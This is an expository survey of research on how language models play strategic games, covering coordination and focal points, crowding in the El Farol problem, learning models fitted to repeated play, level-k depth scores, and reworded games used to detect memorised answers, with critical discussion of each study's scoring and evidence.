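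The researchers' broader claim, that these models do worse in games that require coordination, depends partly on their scoring method. They divided a model's points by the most it could have earned if both players had acted in its favour. In the Battle of the Sexes that maximum is 100 points, and even perfect turn-taking would earn only 85, a score of 0.85. GPT-4 averaged 0.80 in the family of games that includes this one and 0.87 in the prisoner's dilemma family, but that gap is weak evidence of a difference in skill. The games against the alternating program are much better evidence for the claim.

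### Newer models in the same game

Few results exist for the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. Affonso tested models up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with the same payoffs and an alternating partner, but his finding that 25 models have similar coordination rates (62% to 85%) pools this game with five others. One of those is matching pennies, where one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, so a high rate of matching isn't a success. We therefore can't tell from the pooled rates whether newer models have learned to take turns.

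*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on single-round games, presented as 1,535 high-stakes stories. GPT-5.1 wrote the stories from a catalogue of AI risks, turning each suitable risk into a simple two-player game, such as two rival states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each model answered for both sides, so it was in effect playing a copy of itself. An outcome counted as socially beneficial if it gave the two players the highest total payoff. The table shows how often models reached that outcome in three kinds of game. In plain coordination games, the players only have to pick the same option.

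| Model | Battle of the Sexes | Stag hunt | Plain coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68% | 70% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66% | 72% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57% | 31% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57% | 85% | 89% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54% | 55% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 50% | 26% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 84% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 31% | 81% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 23% | 64% | 85% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 80% |

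In the Battle of the Sexes, the average model did no better than two players tossing coins, who would agree half the time. GPT-5 Nano did much worse than chance, as two copies would if each tended to choose its own favourite. Claude Opus 4.5 must have had some tendency that made one copy accept the other's favourite, but we can't tell from its score what that tendency was. It could be as superficial as a preference for the option listed first. In a version of the plain coordination stories with explicit payoffs, shuffling the order of the options for each player lowered the models' scores by 10.5 percentage points on average, though GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 3 to 6.

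### The stag hunt

In the stag hunt, both players prefer the same equilibrium, but aiming for it is risky. Two hunters can each go after a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or a hare, which one can catch alone. Affonso's version has these payoffs:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

It is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. If the other hunter hunts stag with probability $p$, hunting stag yields an average payoff of $4p$ and hunting hare yields $3p + 2(1-p)$, so hunting stag is better only when $p$ is above two-thirds. In Affonso's riskier version, with payoffs of 5, 4 and 3 in place of 4, 3 and 2, the threshold rises to three-quarters.

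A model that hunts hare may therefore be choosing its best response to a doubtful partner. A model that always picks the most cooperative-sounding option would get a perfect score under Cobben and colleagues' scoring without considering its partner. This may be why capable models don't do better in the table. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model that the table leaves out, chose the stag outcome 79% of the time, while GPT-5.2 chose it 31% of the time.

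The same problem affects the study's headline figure, that models missed the socially beneficial action in 39% of cases. Nearly a third of the stories are prisoner's dilemmas, where the beneficial action goes against the player's dominant strategy. Models cooperated in 47% of those, but defected 91% of the time when the researchers removed the story and left only the payoffs. The 39% is a useful measure of how often a pair of models would produce a bad result for everyone, but many of the misses were the actions that maximized the player's own payoff.

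### Focal points

People often manage to coordinate even when nothing in the payoffs favours one equilibrium. They converge on choices that stand out to everybody, which the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points. For example, two people who have to meet in Paris without arranging a place might both go to the Eiffel Tower. Two people who must name the same number from 1 to 100 tend to say 1, 50 or 100.

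The LLM-Coordination benchmark tests models in coordination games where players have no conflicting interests. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) describes it as testing whether a single model can understand and act in situations that require cooperation. The benchmark leaves out the difficulty in the Battle of the Sexes, where the players prefer different equilibria.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, ran a more direct test of focal points with 16 models and 301 people. They asked 12 open questions, such as "name any city in the world". Some participants only had to give a valid answer, some had to match an unknown partner, and some had to differ from one. The researchers measured the agreement rate, which is the chance that two randomly chosen answers are the same. If $m_r$ of $N$ players give answer $r$, it is

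$$A = \sum_r \frac{m_r}{N} \cdot \frac{m_r - 1}{N - 1}.$$

| Pair | Free choice | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two models, including copies | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The models were far better than people at making the same choice as other players, even when different models played together. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched copies of itself 85% of the time. The models were worse when the goal was to make different choices.

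These partners were all other language models, and what stands out to a model may not stand out to a person. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people on 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Its main analysis covers seven open models: three Llama models, two Qwen models, and OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. When choosing freely, the models agreed with one another more than people did. When asked to match, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. On the Nottingham questions, people often used cultural associations, while the models favoured options that were central in some way.

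Aharon and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of the two GPT-oss models and found that more reasoning brought no clear gain and sometimes hurt performance. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long argument and then picked the first option in the list. Because the researchers had shuffled the list, this rule would fail with a partner who saw a different order. A prompt asking for the option most culturally relevant to humans worked much better, and the models then matched or outperformed people.

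Aharon and colleagues came closer to testing models with human partners by scoring the GPT-oss models against students' recorded choices in a bargaining game. Two players each decide who should get every disk on a board. If they agree on a disk, the chosen player receives its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Both models earned about 28.5 points on average, but their human partners would have earned 19 with the smaller model and 32 with the larger one, which was better at avoiding disputes. Telling the larger model to be greedy lowered its average to 27.3. Because the students weren't responding to the models, the result shows only that the larger model's idea of a natural division was close to theirs.

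### Shared habits and reasoning about a partner

Two models can give the same answer because they learned similar habits from similar text, or because each predicted the other's answer. The free-choice column in the table above measures how often shared habits alone produce a match. Copies of one model named the same thing 58% of the time when they had no reason to agree, which would be enough to beat people at matching without any strategic reasoning.

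Models agree more when they try to match, which is evidence of the second, and the raw figures probably understate the increase. The matching and differing prompts told the models to think thoroughly, but the free-choice prompt didn't. When Ballestero and colleagues added that instruction to the free-choice prompt for the 14 models still available, agreement between copies fell to 45%. The same models reached about 73% when trying to match, so the incentive raised agreement by nearly 30 points.

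The answers themselves also changed when the models had to match, which habit alone wouldn't explain. The number 1 made up 6% of their answers when they could name any positive number, and 79% when they had to match. The letter E was their fifth most popular letter when they could choose freely, but made up half of their answers when they had to match. E is the most common letter in English, which makes it a good candidate for a focal point even if it isn't the first letter that comes to mind.

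Some models matched their copies less often when they tried to. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with its copies 89% of the time when choosing freely and 79% when trying to match. Copies that knew this could have matched more often by giving the answers they would have chosen freely.

If a model reasons about its partner, its choices might also depend on who the partner is. Ballestero and colleagues told the models in some runs that they were facing an exact copy, and in others a person. The models discussed this information in their written reasoning, but agreement rates changed by only one or two points. This isn't conclusive, since the number 1 may be the best choice with either partner. Such a small change is harder to justify when the aim is to differ, because an exact copy may make the same choice.

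### Why copies struggle to split up

Differing should be easier than matching. Two players who each name a month at random will differ 92% of the time and match only 8% of the time. But copies given the same prompt draw their answers from the same set of probabilities. If a model gives answer $i$ with probability $p_i$, two copies match with probability

$$\sum_i p_i^2.$$

A model that says Paris 80% of the time and Tokyo 20% of the time matches its copy 68% of the time. A model that always gives the same answer always matches its copy, so it fails when the task is to differ. Any habit that helps copies in one task therefore hurts them in the other. Ballestero and colleagues found this trade-off when they raised the temperature setting, which helped models differ but made them worse at matching.

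More reasoning about the partner doesn't solve the problem, because the copy reasons the same way. If a model avoids Paris because it expects its partner to say it, the copy will too, and both may choose the same obscure city. In their written reasoning, the models usually recognized that they needed an unusual answer, but they still gave matching answers more often than people did. When trying to differ, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched their copies about 12% of the time, GPT-4o 39%, and Gemma 3 27B 93%.

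Players can avoid collisions by randomising or by using some difference between them. When Ballestero and colleagues had models list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, collisions between copies fell from 26% to 12%. The models could therefore do better, but they seldom used this method unprompted. Telling them that their partner was an exact copy made them mention randomness more often but reduced collisions by only two percentage points.

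Failing to choose different options can do practical harm. Ballestero and colleagues give the example of two firms that use AI to screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. In their model, if one firm's AI reads CVs and the other's reads cover letters, 73% of the people each firm hires are highly productive. If both read the same documents, the figure drops to 69%, because both firms make the same mistakes.

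The game of Chicken shows how both sides can do badly by following the same reasoning. Two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping to go straight while the other swerves, and they crash if neither swerves. In Cobben and colleagues' stories based on the game, both sides went straight 6% of the time. This rose to 26% when the prompt added an exchange of messages and to 38% when it added a binding agreement. Models often went straight after reading that the other side would swerve, which is the best response if only one side does it but causes a crash if both do.

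Prompts that described a trusted mediator worked much better. The mediator chooses a pair of actions and privately recommends one to each player. This raised the share of socially beneficial outcomes by 31 percentage points across six models and all six games in the benchmark. In the Battle of the Sexes, a mediator could toss one coin for both players, who would then always meet and average 8.5 points each.

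### Crowding a limited resource

With more than two players, splitting up means sharing a limited number of places. Mori and Johnson based their experiment on the El Farol bar problem, in which a bar is worth visiting only when it isn't too full. In each round, every agent decides whether to go. Those who go score a point if the bar isn't over capacity, and those who stay away score a point if it is. Everybody else loses a point. The agents can't communicate, but they can see recent attendance.

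With four agents and two places at the bar, groups of larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overfilled it in 72.5% of rounds, and groups of smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8%. If each agent had decided by tossing a coin, the rate would have been 31.25%. Mori and Johnson conclude that smarter agents can do worse as a group, though they note that the runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities the prompts gave the agents.

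The coin-toss figure is a demanding standard, since the prompts asked the agents to maximise their own score. Against three coin-tossers, an agent who goes succeeds half the time, and one who stays away succeeds only when all three others go, which is one time in eight. It would pay to go every time. In the equilibrium where all four go with the same probability $p$, both options must succeed equally often:

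$$(1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)^2 = p^3.$$

This gives a $p$ of about 0.65, at which the bar is too full in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models were close to that rate, so their overcrowding isn't evidence of poor reasoning, but the larger models exceeded it.

The personality prompts had an even larger effect. With three agents and one place, each agent in equilibrium decides whether to go by a coin toss, which overfills the bar half the time. Groups told to be optimistic overfilled it in 89% of rounds, groups told to follow trends in 81%, groups told to be contrarian in 70%, and groups told to be cautious in 25%.

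Mori and Johnson attribute the crowding to similar reasoning that synchronises the agents' moves. But their own measure of diversity suggests a simpler cause for the optimists, whose changes in attendance were almost uncorrelated. Each optimist went nearly every time, so the bar filled even though they didn't move in step. Across all the experiments, three agents went every round and never found room.

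## What repeated play reveals about a model's picture of its opponent

In a one-shot game, a single move is the only evidence of what a player believed and how well the player acted on that belief. Repeated play provides more evidence because each move follows a history that researchers can also see, and different ways of learning from that history lead to different moves. Researchers fit several accounts of how a player might learn to the choices and see which predicts them best. Psychologists developed this method to study people and animals. It requires only the choices, so it is useful for language models whose developers don't let outsiders look inside.

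### Three ways to learn from an opponent

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Aamir Sohail and colleagues, August 2026) compares three such accounts in the inspection game, in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee earns 50 cents for working when the employer inspects or for shirking when the employer doesn't, and nothing otherwise.

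A reward learner has no picture of the employer at all. It keeps a value $V$ for each action and moves it towards the latest payoff $R$, at a learning rate $\eta$:

$$V \leftarrow V + \eta\,(R - V).$$

A player using fictitious play tracks how often the employer has failed to inspect. Let $p$ be the believed chance of no inspection, and let $o$ be 1 if the employer has just skipped the inspection and 0 otherwise:

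$$p \leftarrow p + \eta\,(o - p).$$

Influence play adds the expectation that the employer will react. Here $w$ is 1 if the employee has just worked and 0 otherwise, $\hat{w}$ is how likely the employer thought that was, and $\kappa$ is the weight on the reaction:

$$p \leftarrow p + \eta\,(o - p) + \kappa\,(w - \hat{w}).$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.5, the employee works, and the employer inspects. The reward learner earned 50 cents by working, so it is more likely to work again. With $\eta$ at 0.3, the fictitious player lowers $p$ to 0.35. Working now pays 32.5 cents on average and shirking 17.5, so this player also works again. The influence player also considers that the employer has just seen the employee work and may inspect less. In the study's version, an employer who is equally likely to inspect or not expects work only a fifth of the time, so $w - \hat{w}$ is 0.8. With $\kappa$ at 0.25,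 that raises $p$ from 0.35 to 0.55, and shirking becomes the better choice.

The reward learner and the fictitious player agree in this round, but they would diverge over a long run of shirking. The reward learner gets no new information about working while it shirks, whereas the fictitious player uses $p$ to value both actions.

### Choices with errors

No account predicts every move, so each needs a rule for mistakes. The standard one is quantal response, which makes the probability of an action proportional to $\exp(\lambda u)$, where $u$ is the action's expected payoff:

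$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\lambda\,u(a))}{\sum_b \exp(\lambda\,u(b))}.$$

Take the fictitious player who expects 32.5 cents from working and 17.5 from shirking. If $\lambda$ is 0.02, this player works 57% of the time. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, the figure is 95%. At zero the player chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows the player approaches a perfect best response. (The number depends on the unit of payment. A $\lambda$ of 0.2 in cents is a $\lambda$ of 20 in dollars, so values from games with different payoffs aren't directly comparable.)

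Each account now gives a probability to every choice in the record. The researchers find the values of $\eta$, $\kappa$ and $\lambda$ that make the record most probable, then compare how well the accounts predict choices left out of the fit. They use left-out choices because influence play becomes fictitious play when $\kappa$ is zero, so it would always fit the choices used for fitting at least as well. They can also have the fitted account play the game on its own and check whether it behaves like the original player.

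### The inspection game

Sohail and colleagues collected 2,099 model runs and data from 251 people across two games. In the inspection game, 67 people played the employee for 150 rounds, and models did the same in 399 runs. The employer was a program that used influence play, with settings fitted to earlier human data. Some runs used an ordinary prompt, and others used the predict-first prompt that Akata and colleagues had tried on GPT-4. The table gives average earnings per round in cents, with the best-fitting account in brackets.

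| Player | Ordinary prompt | Predict first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 (none beat a player who never learns) | 22.4 (influence play) |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 18.0 (reward learner) | 25.1 (fictitious play) |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 (reward learner) | 27.8 (influence play) |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 (influence play) | not run |
| People | about 27 (influence play) | not run |

GPT-5 and the predict-first GPT-4.1 did about as well as people, and the rest did worse. Deciding whether to work by tossing a coin would earn 25 cents a round on average, whatever the employer did, and three of the four models earned less than that under the ordinary prompt. DeepSeek worked in only 1.4% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 4.8%, which reduces earnings against an employer that keeps track of past choices.

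Asking models to predict what the employer would do raised the earnings of every model that got the prompt, but most of them predicted too poorly to suggest that they had begun to anticipate the employer. Only GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance. DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did reliably worse, yet Gemini's earnings rose by more than half. DeepSeek's rate of working went from 1.4% to 39.6%, and it earned almost exactly what it would have earned by flipping a coin. Becoming less predictable would be enough to explain DeepSeek's gain.

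The fits also need careful interpretation. Under the ordinary prompt, the fitted reward learner gave DeepSeek's actual choices an average probability of about 95%, but a rule of always shirking would also predict them well. When the researchers let the fitted reward learner play by itself, it chose to work 66% of the time, far more often than DeepSeek did.

By contrast, influence play, the account that best fit both people and GPT-5, leaves most of their round-to-round behavior unexplained. The published scores imply that it gave people's actual choices an average probability of only about 54%, and GPT-5's about 57%. It still predicted both better than a model of a player who never learns, and its advantage per choice was more than ten times as large for GPT-5 as for people. In simulations, influence play reproduced how often people worked, how often they switched and what they earned. For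 GPT-5, it reproduced the work rate and earnings but switched in 43% of rounds, compared with GPT-5's 53%.

People with a higher $\kappa$ switched more and earned more, which suggests that $\kappa$ measures something real about them. There is no comparable test within a model, because a hundred runs of GPT-5 hardly differ from one another. Sohail and colleagues accept that this part of the analysis can be interpreted only for people.

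### Opponents of known depth

The second game, rock-paper-scissors, tested whether players adjust to their opponent's depth of reasoning. The opponents were programs at levels 0, 1 and 2. Each match lasted 40 rounds, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. People played all three opponents in turn, while each model run faced only one, and the researchers joined runs for the fitting. They also replaced the names of the moves with the letters J, Q and Z, because models have habits tied to the original names.

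| Player | Change in average score per round for each extra level of the opponent |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.057 |
| People | −0.032 |
| DeepSeek, predict first | −0.116 |
| DeepSeek | −0.233 |

GPT-5 outscored every other group against opponents at every level, and it was the only player to do better as its opponents became more sophisticated. DeepSeek scored nearly half a point less per round against the level-2 program than against the level-0 one. The predict-first prompt halved that decline but didn't significantly change DeepSeek's overall score.

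Sohail and colleagues tested who played one level above their opponent by fitting a learning model in which the player assigns a probability to each level the opponent might have, updates those probabilities after every round, and replies one level above. By this analysis, GPT-5 settled one level above opponents at levels 0, 1, and 2. People and DeepSeek clearly did so against level 0, partly against level 1, and not against level 2.

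This is the best evidence so far that a language model adjusts its depth of reasoning during play, but it has weaknesses. The analysis leaves out the 45% of rounds in which the fitted player had no dominant belief about the opponent. An alternative account with a simpler rule for updating confidence fitted GPT-5's play better once the researchers penalised complexity. GPT-5 runs that spent more rounds at the correct depth also didn't reliably score higher. The correlation was 0.12 by one measure and −0.07 by another, and neither was statistically significant. This isn't strong evidence against the depth-adjustment account, because the runs were nearly identical and left little variation for a correlation to detect. GPT-5 also had the last ten rounds in its prompt and no time limit, while people had to rely on memory and respond within three seconds.

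DeepSeek's results show that the best-fitting account of a model's play doesn't describe a fixed ability that the model carries from game to game. Under the ordinary prompt, the reward learner fitted DeepSeek's play best in the inspection game, and the elaborate depth-tracking account fitted it best in rock-paper-scissors. Under the predict-first prompt, fictitious play fitted best in both games. So the predict-first prompt made DeepSeek look more sophisticated in the inspection game and less sophisticated in rock-paper-scissors.

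### Programs that describe the player

When researchers fit accounts of behavior to a player's moves, they can only choose from a list of accounts written with people in mind. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had software write the accounts instead. The team, from the University of Texas at Austin and Google DeepMind, used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. A program scored well if it predicted a player's next move and was short and simple enough to read.

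The data came from rock-paper-scissors games of 300 rounds against 15 bots. Seven bots follow a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever beats the opponent's previous move. The other eight look for patterns in the opponent's moves and counter the move they predict. An earlier experiment had recorded 411 people playing these bots. Wang and colleagues added 20 games against each bot for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the open model GPT OSS 120B.

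Both Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did. Against the fixed-rule bots, much of their advantage came from finding the pattern sooner, and people eventually reached a similar win rate. Neither people nor models beat the most complex fixed-rule bot. The two hardest adaptive bots exploited people and GPT OSS 120B, so both won less often than they would have by playing randomly. The other three models did slightly better than random play. GPT OSS 120B got worse as its games went on, possibly because it couldn't use a longer history.

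The differences may come from the size of the table each program uses to forecast the opponent's next move from past moves. For people and GPT OSS 120B, the table only counts how often the opponent has played each move. For the Gemini models, it has nine entries, which record what the opponent tends to play after each of its own moves. GPT-5.1's table has 27 entries, enough to include one more piece of context.

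Suppose a bot cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back. A simple count of its moves ends up at a third for each, which doesn't help predict the next one. A player with a nine-entry table of which move follows which can learn that paper follows rock and win nearly every round. But a player could beat this bot without any picture of its opponent. Every program except GPT OSS 120B's also keeps a table of which replies have worked after each pair of moves, and a player could learn from that table alone that scissors wins after the bot plays rock.

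None of the programs represents the opponent as modelling the player in return, so Wang and colleagues class both people and models as level 1. That looks inconsistent with GPT-5 reaching level 3 against a level-2 program. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are different models and faced different opponents, but people show the same discrepancy. Sohail and colleagues found that people were best described as players who track their opponent's depth of reasoning, while Wang and colleagues found that a simple count was enough to describe people's forecasts. Sohail and colleagues start from a list of accounts that includes levels, whereas Wang and colleagues choose the shortest program that predicts almost as well as the best one. The depth that researchers find therefore depends partly on the accounts they allow. Wang and colleagues call their programs hypotheses about how players decide, not established mechanisms.

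### A depth score for 22 models

In *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had 22 models play 13 one-shot games 30 times each. They fitted truncated quantal response to the choices, which combines the cognitive hierarchy with the error rule above. As before, τ is the average number of steps. A player at step k has precision $\lambda_k = \gamma k$, where γ reflects how demanding the game is, so players who reason more steps make fewer errors, and a step-0 player chooses at random. The table shows τ for seven of the models in four of the games.

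| Model | Competitive | Cooperation | Mixed-motive | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 | 2.85 |
| o3-mini | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 0.22 |
| Granite 3.1 MoE (3 billion parameters) | 1.10 | 3.40 | 3.90 | 1.56 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.99 | 0.38 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.43 | 0.36 |

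The three reasoning models at the top of the table took first place, sometimes jointly, in most of the 13 games. But o1-preview had the lowest score of all 22 models in the basic mixed-motive game, where a very small model from IBM had the highest. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest score in the basic competitive game. Prompting models to reason step by step didn't help consistently. It raised Claude 3 Opus's score from 1.13 to 4.26 in the competitive game but lowered it from 3.39 to 0.27 in the cooperation game.

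Swings of this size suggest that τ measures more than depth. The mixed-motive games include the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is dominant. A player at any step above 0 should therefore defect more often than not, and the formula cannot describe a player who chooses to cooperate. The closest it can come is random play, with a τ near zero, so it would not distinguish a thoughtful cooperator from a model that guesses.

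Each score is also based on little data. In a game with two options, 30 answers from one role amount to a single percentage, which many combinations of τ and γ can produce. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* covers quantal response scores in more detail.

### Models that stay at one level

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a June 2026 study by Teo, who also reviewed comparisons between models and people, reaches a much less flattering conclusion. Teo tested open models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and argues that such a model retrieves a level of reasoning that its training has linked to a type of game, then stays at that level whatever happens.

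In the guessing game, each model's answers clustered at one or two numbers. The 32-billion-parameter model guessed 44.44 at every temperature, with almost no variation. That doesn't match any of the usual level-k guesses, but it equals 100 multiplied twice by two-thirds, so the model may have started from the highest number allowed instead of the average. When Teo compressed the parameters of the 3-billion-parameter model to four bits, it guessed about 0.91, which would make it a level-10 player. In eight-bit form, it guessed about 44.5. No theory of reasoning depth would predict that storing parameters more precisely could remove ten steps of reasoning, so this is good evidence that the 0.91 didn't come from such reasoning.

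Teo tested repeated play with a public goods game. Four players receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and choose how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so contributing nothing is the dominant strategy, although everyone does better if everyone contributes. Human players start by contributing about half their tokens, then contribute 0.91 fewer tokens each round. The models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size.

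Teo also told models what the other players would contribute on average and asked for their own contribution. For each extra token from the others, the 32-billion-parameter model gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more, depending on temperature, which is close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave 0.12 to 0.23 tokens more. Teo concludes that the larger model can respond to others but doesn't revise its beliefs during the game.

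The flat contributions are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the four players were copies of one model. Suppose each copy gives 4 tokens plus 0.6 times the average it expects the others to give. If each expects 10, all four give 10, see that they were right, and give 10 again. Contributions would therefore stay flat even if the copies updated their beliefs perfectly. Human contributions fall partly because some people give less than the rest of their group, and those who had hoped to match the others then give less too. A test for updating would have to replace one of the four players with a program that cuts its contribution halfway through the game.

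### Size, training or task

GPT-5 appears to adjust to its opponent, but the Qwen models appear not to. The models differ in size, reasoning training and what the experimenters asked them to do, and the evidence on each difference is uneven.

Size alone explains little. Within the Qwen family, larger models responded more to a stated contribution, but Llama 3.1 405B scored below the 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three of the four games in the table. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tests the effect of size more directly by having models play 50-round matches of a hide-and-seek game against programs that learn. The seeker gains a point for choosing the same of two options as the hider and loses one otherwise. Against a second-order program, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model lost 4.9 points per match as seeker, while the 72-billion-parameter model lost 13.0. The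 larger model also did worse as hider.

There is stronger evidence that reasoning training helps models respond to their opponents. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Chaipat, Das and Dube, 2026) studied a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by training a Qwen 2.5 model on R1's written reasoning. It comes from the same family as Teo's models and is smaller than the largest of them, yet it changes its play in response to its opponent. The model played a 30-round prisoner's dilemma without being told when the game would end. In one match against a program that always cooperates, it cooperated for seven rounds, inferred that the program would never retaliate, and defected for the remaining 23.

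The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning after every sentence and asked what kind of opponent it was facing. The model usually settled on an answer before it settled on a move. Against a program that always cooperates, its belief typically stopped changing 40% of the way through its reasoning. Its decision to cooperate or defect typically became final only near the end, whatever the opponent.

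The model had far more trouble identifying tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. In 94.6% of the rounds where it settled on the wrong opponent, it had identified the right one earlier in the same reasoning and then rejected it. It also expressed less doubt as a match went on, whether or not its belief was correct. Some of these mistakes are excusable, because the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, and ten rounds of mutual defection look the same whether the opponent is tit-for-tat or a program that always defects. The model would have to risk cooperating to tell them apart.

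Reasoning training isn't a complete explanation either. GPT OSS 120B is a reasoning model, but its results still declined over long games. When Xie and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of the smaller GPT OSS 20B from low to medium to high, its share of good moves as hider barely changed (48%, 47% and 48%).

The difference in tasks probably explains much of the conflict between these results. A rock-paper-scissors player can only win consistently by finding a pattern in the opponent's moves, so a failure to learn shows up in the score. In the public goods game, the action that pays most is the same whatever the others do, and a player grouped with identical copies of itself sees no unexpected behavior to learn from. Nobody has yet compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reasoning-trained version of it on both kinds of game, using the same prompts.

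### Behaviour as if the model held beliefs

Even a perfect fit would show only that a model behaves *as if* it held certain beliefs. Xie and colleagues make this point about Sohail and colleagues' fits, since a model's actual computation could be quite different from the account that best predicts its choices. In their hide-and-seek game with two options, a player who thinks the opponent has a 51% chance of hiding on the left makes the same move as one who thinks the chance is 99%. Both players therefore get the same payoff, though one of them may be badly wrong about the opponent.

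Because the opponents in that game are programs with explicit beliefs, Xie and colleagues could check a model's estimates of those beliefs against the true values. They showed GPT-5.4 records of past matches and asked it to estimate the probability the opponent assigned to each of its rival's moves. Its estimates were less accurate than answering 50% every time. When the researchers supplied the correct belief, GPT-5.4 chose the best action 96% of the time, compared with 67% when it relied on its own estimate. This comparison covers only 54 decisions from six matches, and a simple rule could turn the supplied belief into the right move, but the result suggests that GPT-5.4 is much better at using an opponent's beliefs than at inferring them from past matches.

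A model may still have information that it reports poorly. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* trained probes, which are simple statistical models, to recover facts about the game from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B just before each move. In four of five tests, including one on the opponent's strategy in a repeated game, the probes were more accurate than the models' own statements. Playing the best response to what the probes recovered would have improved the payoff in about 95% of games.

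A reader trained only on the list of past moves identified the opponent's strategy nearly as well as readers trained on the models' internal activity, so that result may show little more than counting moves. The readers trained on internal activity had a much clearer advantage in identifying the opponent's type, which requires combining the moves with the payoffs. But pushing that activity towards a particular belief had only a weak effect on the models' moves, so an account fitted to those moves would miss most of what the models had inferred about their opponents.

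## Reworded and newly generated games

The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the guessing game appear with their solutions in textbooks, lecture notes and web pages, the kinds of text language models learn from. A model that gives the right answer may therefore be recalling it. Some earlier results suggest this. GPT-4 appeared to think more than two steps ahead in the guessing game when the target was two-thirds, but only about half a step when it was half.

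Chess has the same problem. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) reports that language models on Game Arena, a platform where they play one another, kept opening with a few memorised lines, especially the Sicilian Defence. The platform now has a version of chess that starts each game from one of twenty popular openings, to separate calculation from memory of opening theory.

Researchers can change a game's story and keep its payoffs, change the payoffs and keep the story, or generate a new game. The first two remedies work like the altered false-belief stories, and Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli's payoff table without a story is a small step towards the third.

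### One payoff table, two stories

Take a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5, 5 | 2, 10 |
| Defect | 10, 2 | 3, 3 |

The players are chief executives at a one-off business meeting in one prompt and friends looking for a compromise in the other. The payoffs are identical, and defecting is the dominant strategy in both.

| Business story | Friends story | What could explain it |
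|---|---|---|
| Defects | Defects | The model follows the payoffs, remembers the textbook answer, or always picks the same option |
| Cooperates | Cooperates | The model prefers cooperation whatever the setting, or always picks the same option |
| Defects | Cooperates | The story changes what the model is trying to achieve |

A new belief about the other player can't explain the last pattern, because defecting pays more whatever the other player does. In a stag hunt, such a belief could explain it, since a friend may be more likely to cooperate than a rival executive.

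Changing the payoffs helps resolve the ambiguity in the first pattern. The business story can stay the same while a player gets 10 for mutual cooperation, 5 for defecting alone, 3 for cooperating alone and 2 for mutual defection. Cooperating is then dominant, meaning it is the better choice whatever the other player does. A model that follows the payoffs will switch to cooperating, while one that has memorised "defect" or favours a particular option won't switch. Switching shows only that the model read the payoffs, because choosing a dominant strategy doesn't require predicting the other player's move.

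### The first framing experiments

Lorè and Heydari (2024) combined both remedies in *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*. They paired each of four games with each of five stories and ran each combination 300 times on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2. The games used the same four payoffs (10, 5, 3 and 2) in different arrangements. Besides the two stories above, they used a summit between national leaders, an environmental negotiation between companies, and a talk between colleagues competing for a promotion.

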